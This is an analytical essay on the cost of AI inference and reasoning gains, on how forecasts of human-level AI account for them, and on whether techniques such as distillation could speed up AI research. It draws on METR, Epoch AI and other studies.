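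Epoch AI gives the example of a job that an agent can first do for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. But the fall in prices could slow, either because distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest or because models below some size may not be able to work well as agents.

On this evidence, high inference costs delay the use of an ability more than they prevent it. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, an agent that cost a hundred times a person's wage when it could first do a job would match that wage after two to three years. Until then, only the richest buyers could use it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarce computing capacity will push up the price of the best models while most users turn to smaller ones. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he expected developers to keep adding price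 tiers, each ten times as expensive as the last, which would end the period when everyone could use the same model.

### What an eightfold fall in price buys

The practical value of cheaper compute depends on how steeply cost rises with task length. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $15, an eighth of the $120 a person would cost, and compute prices fall eightfold each year. The table shows the longest task the agent could do for $15.

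| | Cost proportional to length | Each doubling costs eight times more |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| After one year | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| After two years | 64 hours | 4 hours |

The same fall in price allows three doublings a year in one case and one in the other. With AISI's ratio of about three, it would allow nearly two.

An employer can spend more than $15 on a longer task, because it saves more wages. In the right-hand column, each doubling of length multiplies the agent's cost by eight and the person's by two, so the agent's cost as a share of the wage quadruples. That share is an eighth on a one-hour task and reaches the full wage at about 2.8 hours. This break-even length rises to 8 hours after a year and about 23 hours after two. It grows by one and a half doublings a year, which is faster than under the fixed budget but half as fast as when cost is proportional to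 length.

If the time horizon of the best models doubled more often than that, agents could do a growing range of tasks that people would still do more cheaply. The lag Ord predicts would then appear even if prices fell eightfold a year. When cost is proportional to task length, the agent in this example is cheaper than a person at every length it can manage.

### The cost of a correct answer

Hourly cost leaves out failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include them by estimating the average cost per success:

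cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of a correct answer

If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs $8 on average. This average is the cost-of-pass, and it is infinite for a model that never succeeds. Erol and colleagues also define a frontier cost for each problem, which is the lowest cost of a correct answer from any model or a qualified expert.

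Extra reasoning lowers the cost of hard problems but wastes money on easy ones. On AIME 2024, a buyer who could use either an expert or the small Llama-3.1-8B would have paid an average of $15.33 per problem. With o3-mini in place of Llama, the average fell to $2.03. For adding two-digit numbers, however, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama.

Erol and colleagues found that majority voting rarely paid for itself, and the formula shows why. A vote among five answers costs five times as much as one answer, so it breaks even only if it makes success five times as likely. A model that is already right 60% of the time can become at most 1.7 times as likely to succeed. But the comparison assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free and keep trying until one appears. A buyer who can't check answers may reasonably pay for a vote to avoid acting on a wrong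 one.

Another assumption is that retries are independent. An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance of solving any task on each attempt, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. In the first case, o3's $525 attempts would produce a success for $1,050 on average. In the second, paying for more attempts at a failed task would be useless, and the employer would still need a person to do it.

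*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested agents on long command-line tasks, reports costs ranging from $19 per solved task for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most. At $120 an hour, $838 would pay a person for about seven hours. Whether Astra was expensive depends on how long a person would need for the tasks that only Astra could solve.

On AI research and development tasks, a slightly higher score cost more than five times as much. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest best-of-three score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per attempt, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Three attempts at a task would therefore cost about $270 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $50 with GPT-5.5.

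### People and agents at equal budgets

METR's 2024 benchmark RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks with numerical scores. Its best-of-k scoring divides a total time budget among k separate attempts and keeps the highest score. Agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, because people gained more from additional time.

METR (2026) turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. If agents did better at every budget, the measure would have no finite value.

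METR estimated the cost of human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and used a language model to estimate the work behind each contribution. It concluded that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, at a labour cost of roughly $2,500.

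Six models then started from a record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on experiments with 32 graphics chips. METR reran their solutions, because random variation in training time can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and cut training time by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of that reduction, and considered much of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs".

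The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers its estimate of human effort highly uncertain, partly because it leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on. METR's study may also have made agents look more expensive than they need to be. The experiments agents ran accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks a better setup would reduce that. A better setup would not do much to increase the largest improvement the agents could find, since their curves had flattened.

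An agent that beats a person with a $3,000 budget does not necessarily beat a person with $30,000 when it is run ten times. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches soon picks everything there, and a second run finds little that is new. People are slower at first but can reach higher. RE-Bench's best-of-k scoring has a similar limit, because it keeps the best of several attempts and does not combine what they each discovered.

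The expenditure horizon is also larger than the money an employer saves. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then gets stuck, while a person would cost $2,500 to find the same one. The horizon is $2,500, but the employer saves only $2,000 and should switch to the person after spending $500. METR estimates that people put about $250,000 of labour into the whole contest, so even the best agent replaced only a small part of it. These runs tested agents working alone. People who use agents as assistants might save much more, or might save less if the agents distract them.

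### What businesses choose to use

Buyers' choices are another kind of evidence on whether the extra reasoning is worth its price. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reports that weekly requests per active business user to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. Total requests per user rose 1.4-fold, so the large models' share grew about 2.5-fold. Technical departments used the large models most.

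This is a company's account of demand for its own products, and it measures requests rather than spending. Businesses may have found the large models worth paying for, but the figures don't show whether the work cost less than an employee would have. OpenAI also released three new model families during the period, so price changes or curiosity about them could explain some of the growth.

OpenAI also checked whether usage grew most where the models had improved most. Across 19 kinds of department, the correlation between gains on a benchmark of professional tasks and growth in the large models' share of requests was 0.34. Differences in benchmark gains would therefore account for only about an eighth of the variation in that growth.

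## How the gains enter forecasts of human-level AI

A forecaster who accounts for post-training enhancements has to decide whether they raise AI's abilities once or make them grow faster every year. The two assumptions can lead to quite different dates for human-level AI.

Many forecasts measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose human-level AI would take 100,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The wait in years is

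wait = log(growth still needed) / log(growth per year)

or about 4.3 years. If an enhancement is worth ten times the training compute but developers can benefit from it only once, 10,000-fold growth remains and the wait falls to 3.4 years. If new enhancements instead add an extra threefold gain every year, effective compute grows 45-fold a year and the wait falls to 3.0 years. These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI would take, or whether any amount would be enough.

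The table gives the wait in years for three different distances.

| Growth still needed | No enhancement | One tenfold gain | Threefold gain every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 100,000-fold | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 10-billion-fold | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 |

In this example, the one-off gain saves about ten months however long the wait is, while the yearly gain shortens any wait by 29%. The yearly gain therefore changes forecasts most for people who think human-level AI is far away. A one-off gain saves more time when effective compute is otherwise growing slowly. If it grew only threefold a year, the same tenfold gain would save about two years.

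A threefold yearly gain that stops after two years amounts to a one-time ninefold gain. Forecasters who include a yearly gain therefore also have to estimate how long it will last.

### Forecasts that count the gains separately

Tom Davidson built a tradeoff between training and inference compute into a forecast six months before the survey of enhancements he wrote with colleagues. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models when AI could "readily" automate all cognitive tasks, meaning that switching to AI would be profitable, organisations could do it within a year, and there would be enough chips to replace everyone who does the work now.

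Davidson's best guess was that training such a system would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He calculated that by the time anyone could afford that, the world's chips could run about 10 trillion copies of the system. A developer could use some of this capacity to make up for a smaller training run. In one of his examples, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute runs on enough chips for 100 billion full-sized systems and matches the output of 1 billion of them. He thought this approach could make the necessary training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

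The evidence for the trade came from experiments such as Jones's work on Hex and OpenAI's finding that choosing the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. The saving of five years also depends on effective compute growing slowly from other sources. In a simple version of Davidson's model, without AI helping in research, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so a gain of 10 to 1,000 times is worth two to six years. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the same gain would be worth ten months to two and a half years. The trade also requires spare chips, and the world will have fewer of them if human-level AI takes much less training than Davidson guessed and so arrives earlier.

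In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress over the four years after GPT-4 by counting orders of magnitude. He expected more computation and better algorithms to increase effective compute by about five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, the same 100,000-fold growth as in the example above. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps, such as having to answer without working through the steps. He concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

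Aschenbrenner gave no total for unhobbling because he found it hard to express in effective compute. He estimated that chain of thought was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematics and reasoning, and he expected a much larger gain from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, while using millions would be like thinking for several months. He suggested that this increase of about four orders of magnitude in inference compute might be worth three orders of magnitude in pre-training compute.

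That exchange rate comes from Hex, and the first measurements on language models were less favourable. Epoch AI estimated that extended thinking improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as much as tripling its training compute would have, whereas the Hex rate would have predicted a gain equivalent to 7 to 12 times the training compute. If Claude's rate held while thinking increased by four orders of magnitude, the gain would match about 30 to 80 times the training compute, rather than 1,000 times.

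In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume that gains made after training recur every year. They multiply 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute by a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows over tenfold a year. Another threefold gain from post-training enhancements raises this to over 30-fold. At 30-fold a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in just over four years, compared with six years at tenfold.

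The extra factor of three is an informal estimate from Anthropic's safety policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that nearly all the enhancements in the 2023 survey dated from 2022 and 2023, so there was little history for projecting a yearly rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that the threefold gain would raise the growth of AI's total research effort from 25-fold to 75-fold a year. But they assume that all new inference compute goes to running more copies, whereas many enhancements use more compute per copy. If an enhancement takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies. The 75-fold figure is therefore right only if the enhancements need no extra compute to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the threefold gain out of their scenarios for the next decade, so their main conclusions don't depend on it.

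### Forecasts that extend the time horizon

Other forecasters extrapolate from what models have already done by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relies heavily on this measure. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. In January 2026, METR published estimates for different starting dates. The last column of the table shows how long a 50% horizon would take to grow at each rate from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours. Sixteen hours is about the longest horizon that METR's tasks could then measure reliably.

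| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

A fit that starts later has a smoother trend, but it relies on fewer models and would miss an older pattern. The estimate also depends on the tasks. With its previous set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165.3 days since 2023. The new set shortened this by a fifth but hardly changed the estimate for the whole period. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models, shows similar doubling times, about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

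Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, but if horizons double every 131 days, a 40% increase brings future milestones forward by only about two months. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the true doubling time could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

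It is harder to tell whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

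The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 60 minutes in February 2025. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore overstates how much models improved over that stretch. But progress stayed fast afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days, or 130 if METR's later correction lowered its horizon by the full 20%. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but Fithian's finding doesn't explain this part of the acceleration.

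### Why a reasoning bonus counts the gain twice

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 16-hour horizon and assumes it doubles every four months, which gives a one-month horizon in about 13.5 months. The forecaster then reads that reasoning training improved performance as much as ten times the training compute would have, and moves the date earlier.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied two families of open models in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and estimated that ten times as much training compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This is about one and a half doublings, so the forecaster would take roughly six months off the wait.

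But the model with the 16-hour horizon already reasons at length, and the spread of reasoning models helped produce the four-month doubling time. The starting point and the trend both include the gain from reasoning, so the forecaster should not add it again.

The bonus would be appropriate in a forecast based only on training compute, such as Davidson's, or in one that extended a trend from models that answered without reasoning. A forecaster using measured performance can also adjust for tests that gave models too few tokens, since larger token budgets can change both the horizon and how fast it grows.

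A trend fitted to all models since 2019 gives a lot of weight to years before reasoning training, so it will underestimate progress if the newer pace lasts. A trend fitted only to models since 2024 will overestimate progress if much of those models' improvement came from gains that developers can't repeat. Forecasters who choose a fitting period are therefore also judging, perhaps without noticing, whether the gains happen once or recur every year.

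Forecasts of general AI changed little after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), the date on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, moved a year earlier to mid-2031, and a question on Manifold, a prediction market, moved from 2030 to 2029. The post suggests that forecasters had already allowed for gains like o3's, because chain of thought was not new. The Metaculus date had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so the one-year change may not have been a response to o3.

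### Whether reasoning models changed the pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure than the time horizon, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, it found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

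The change in Epoch AI's trend only roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. It came five months before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. A small shift in the fitted date could close that gap, so the timing neither establishes nor rules out reasoning as the cause.

The best score on the index rose from 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 12 points a year. It then rose to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If reasoning had produced only a single gain, the index would have jumped once and then returned to its old rate of about 8 points a year.

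The first reasoning gain also seems too small to explain the faster growth alone. Growing 1.9 times as fast from April 2024 to September 2026 would add about 2.2 years of progress at the old pace. If a year at the old pace was equivalent to a 15-fold increase in effective compute, a tenfold gain from reasoning would account for ten months of that added progress, or about two-fifths. This estimate is crude because nobody has shown that the index rises in step with effective compute, but it suggests that later improvements in reasoning, or something else, contributed more than the first gain.

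The rapid catch-up in reinforcement learning compute could explain a faster pace that lasts several years and then ends. On the index, this would so far look the same as a permanently higher growth rate, because both would produce a steeper line up to 2026.

The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. If developers got better mainly at training models for tasks whose results can be checked, which make up most benchmarks, the index would accelerate more than AI's general ability did.

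More recently, AI has begun to help with its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a report that METR published on 5 November after studying Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as in a comparison period that began in March 2024 and already included the first reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

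METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the unreleased models make an important difference, because with only the public ones, someone could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

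### Forecasts of delay

Toby Ord expects human-level AI later because the gains that reinforcement learning provided for little computation are ending, and longer reasoning will have to replace them. He also thinks growth in pre-training compute has stalled. Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because the model writes a long answer and learns little more than whether the result was right, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information for the same computation.

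If Ord is right, forecasters who extend the trend since 2024 have mistaken a one-off gain for a yearly one. Leaving out a reasoning bonus would not be enough to correct this, because their growth rate would also be too high. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by September 2026. This doesn't refute Ord, who said in his discussion of the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument concerns gains from more compute, so better algorithms could still keep progress going, and falling prices could make longer reasoning affordable.

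Whitfill and colleagues expect delays for a different reason. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments that also take compute. Once the initial adjustment is over, this gives

growth in horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in research and training compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that e stayed constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

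They applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for the more demanding milestone because more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slow growth.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the main assumption by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. When they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because developers trained them on too little text for their size. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

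The model also assumes that research is limited by compute, not labour, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without more chips. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues left inference compute out of their compute figures, which is the most important omission for post-training enhancements. Some of the recent growth in horizons came from models using more tokens on each task, but in the formula all of the growth comes from research and training. The delay could be shorter if users can keep increasing inference compute after training slows, or longer if a shortage of chips limits both.

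The 2029 date also assumes the older seven-month doubling time. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. The slowdown would then delay only milestones that require longer horizons or higher reliability.

Results from everyday work suggest a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. Naam attributes the gap partly to the fact that benchmarks tend to use clear tasks that software can mark as right or wrong.

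The record covers only four months at one company, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, a forecast about replacing human work depends more on these tasks than on benchmark tasks of the same length.

### Where current forecasts stand

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements. The main Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to pass several cognitive and robotics tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote one of these tests, a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio while trying to identify the machine.

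In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast for human-level AI was mid-2030. By 26 July 2026, while reasoning models were spreading, it had moved more than two years later, to October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. The question's robotics tests may explain some of this shift, since longer written reasoning does little to help a machine handle objects. A separate question about "weakly general AI", which sets a lower bar, stood at August 2028.

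The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a much more demanding standard, in which AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

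The AI Futures Project expects change much sooner than the institute's experts do, and Naam says its recent updates still project runaway progress fairly soon. Inference compute alone can't explain most of this gap. A group that extends a fast trend in software tasks will reach an early date, while a panel that has to imagine AI outperforming professionals in every office job must consider many more obstacles.

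| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | How it treats inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 (median) | Can replace some training; there must be enough to run the copies |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Plausible by 2027 | Adds longer thinking as a separate gain |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 50% success on month-long software tasks | 2033 | Leaves it out |
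| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes cognitive and robotics tests | October 2032 | No running cost in the definition above |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | No running cost in the definition above |

Running cost could affect when a system counts as human-level AI, depending on the forecast's definition. A system that passed every Metaculus test at enormous expense might resolve the Metaculus question long before it could compete with human workers. Under Davidson's definition, it would not count until it was profitable to use and there were enough chips to run it widely.

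METR's latest update also shows why the type of work matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

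Models did worse at work that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers many occupations that depend on such judgement, and a doubling time measured on checkable software tasks is a poor guide to when AI will master them.

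## Whether the gains speed up AI research itself

Most of these forecasts extrapolate from past growth, so their dates will be too late if AI speeds up the research behind that growth. Post-training enhancements could contribute to this speedup in several ways. AI systems doing research could think longer about each problem. Developers could train a model to quickly give answers it first reached through long reasoning. AI systems could also search for new enhancements themselves.

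### Fewer researchers who think longer

The chips that train a frontier model can run many copies of it afterwards. Ord's Forethought essay cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If each copy needs more inference compute to work as well as a good researcher, the same chips can run fewer copies. A cluster that could run 10 million copies could run only 10,000 if each used 1,000 times as much compute.

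The loss is smaller when compared with getting the same ability from a larger training run, because a model trained with more compute usually has more parameters and so takes more compute to run. The essay's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so a thousandfold increase in inference is worth about 126 times the pre-training compute. If the developer split that evenly between more parameters and more data, as is standard, the model would have about 11 times as many parameters, and the cluster could run about 900,000 copies. Thinking longer would therefore give the developer about a ninetieth as many equally able researchers as training the larger model.

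Falling prices will make up some of the difference, but a laboratory with a fixed set of chips benefits only from better algorithms, not from sellers' lower profits or from hardware it hasn't bought. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. At that rate, the cluster would take about 6.3 years to go from 10,000 copies back to 10 million, or just over three if the laboratory also tripled its stock of chips every year.

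A laboratory could use half its cluster to run 5 million ordinary copies of a model for routine coding, and the other half to run 5,000 copies that each use 1,000 times as much compute to decide which experiments to run.

Chips may not be the main limit on the number of AI agents doing research now. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and more chips would do little to shorten that wait.

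The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar problem in June, when human review of code had become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of the work it speeds up and how much faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. However fast AI does its 80%, the whole job can't go more than five times faster. Agents that think longer could increase the overall speedup if they make fewer mistakes and need less supervision.

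### Turning expensive reasoning into cheap answers

A developer can give a model more inference compute to improve its answers, which is called amplification, and then train a new model to produce the improved answers directly, which is called distillation. The developer pays for the long reasoning once instead of on every task, and every later user of the new model benefits.

Suppose an amplified answer takes 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one, and a developer collects a million amplified answers for training. That takes as much compute as a billion ordinary answers, or a trillion tokens if an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long. For a model like the larger DeepSeek-V4, generating that many tokens would take about 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

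AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017, shows what can happen when a developer repeats the cycle many times. Its network looks at a position and estimates how likely a skilled player would be to choose each move, and how likely the current player is to win. Each round of training had three parts:

1. The program played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it called the network thousands of times to search through possible continuations.
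2. The training software adjusted the network so that its immediate choice of moves came closer to what the search had found, and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next round, which made the search stronger too.

With search, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. Within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer predict the search's results meaningfully better.

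The Forethought essay gives these ratings on the Elo scale:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played at about professional level. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points higher than its opponent should win 10^(d/400) games for every game it loses. AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 2,130 points higher than the network alone, so it should win more than 200,000 games for every loss. AlphaGo Lee should have beaten the network alone about 98% of the time.

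Distillation therefore gave the network a lot of skill that it could use with little computation, but the program still needed search to play far better than people. If language models behave the same way, amplification and distillation could quickly produce a very capable AI researcher, but its best work would still take a lot of computation.

### How far language models have followed

Through distillation, DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate R1 and used an R1 model to help train V3, a conventional model that takes less compute to run. The smaller models still reason at length, so they save compute mostly by using fewer parameters for each token. Distillation made R1's abilities available with less compute, but for the distilled models to surpass R1, DeepSeek would have to use extra compute to get better answers from them, train them on those answers, and repeat the process. AlphaGo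 Zero went through more than a thousand rounds of a similar process, with 25,000 games in each.

Ord suggests training each new language model to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning. A model can learn shortcuts for familiar problems, but according to the theory of chain of thought, some long calculations will always need written steps.

Ord says it is "not at all clear" that the cycle would work for language models. It might soon level off, need ever larger networks or take too long per round. Whether it works also depends on how well a model can use extra compute. A model that gains nothing from reasoning for longer than it did in training offers little to distil. This is one reason to think the compute extrapolation Tillman describes could matter for takeoff. A model that keeps improving when it reasons for much longer can produce better training material for its successor.

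Reliable checking is the harder requirement. In Go, the rules decide who won, so each round can correct the network's mistakes even when the search made the same ones. Proof checkers and good unit tests can provide similarly reliable checks in mathematics and programming. For essays, Ord suggests generating many drafts, editing them several times and keeping those that score best for originality, insight and freedom from detectable errors. But if the scoring rewards confident writing as if it were insight, training will make the model write more confidently, and the problem will be worse at the start of the next round.

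Harder problems make this worse, as they do in repeated sampling, because a larger share of the answers that an imperfect check accepts are wrong. A developer who moves to harder problems each round will eventually train the model mostly on wrong answers, unless the check also improves.

Parts of AI research are easy to check. A program can test whether new code runs faster or a model scores higher. It is much harder to tell whether a research direction will matter in two years, so this method will probably improve AI's engineering before its judgement about what to study.

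### Searching for enhancements automatically

AI systems might also speed up progress by inventing new enhancements. Most enhancements in the 2023 survey took less than 1% of the original training compute, and a new prompt or scaffold needs no training at all. An AI researcher could try thousands of such ideas with the compute used for one large training run. If progress can come from small experiments, a shortage of chips will slow it less.

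A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI, and research compute is the compute they use to test ideas. The table shows the effect of having ten times the labour and the same research compute. The middle row uses Greenblatt's exponents, and the other rows use hypothetical ones.

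| Exponent on research compute | Exponent on labour | Speed-up from ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.3× |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 3.5× |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0× |

If cheap enhancements make research less dependent on compute, the top row may be closer to the truth. Testing an enhancement can cost a lot, though, even if installing it doesn't. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, testing one idea on 500 tasks with five attempts at each would cost $25,000. Testing a thousand ideas would cost $25 million, and more if the ideas make a model think longer.

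Experiments on training methods can also use a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues needed over 400,000 GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning recipes. Even in the NanoGPT contest, where the model is tiny, experiments made up most of the cost of most AI runs. The best agent in the contest found only a small improvement before its progress flattened. The contest is direct evidence that AI can search for improvements, but not that it can keep finding large ones.

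Choosing good experiments would reduce the compute an AI researcher needs. A gentic.news summary of a paper by Anthropic reports a test of how well models choose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The summary still lists research taste, such as recognising a dead end, among the things people do better.

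Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more research compute. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour and ten times the research compute together make progress ten times faster, compared with 3.5 times for the labour alone. Tadepalli estimates that, after allowing for this extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, whereas METR put AI's share at about 80%.

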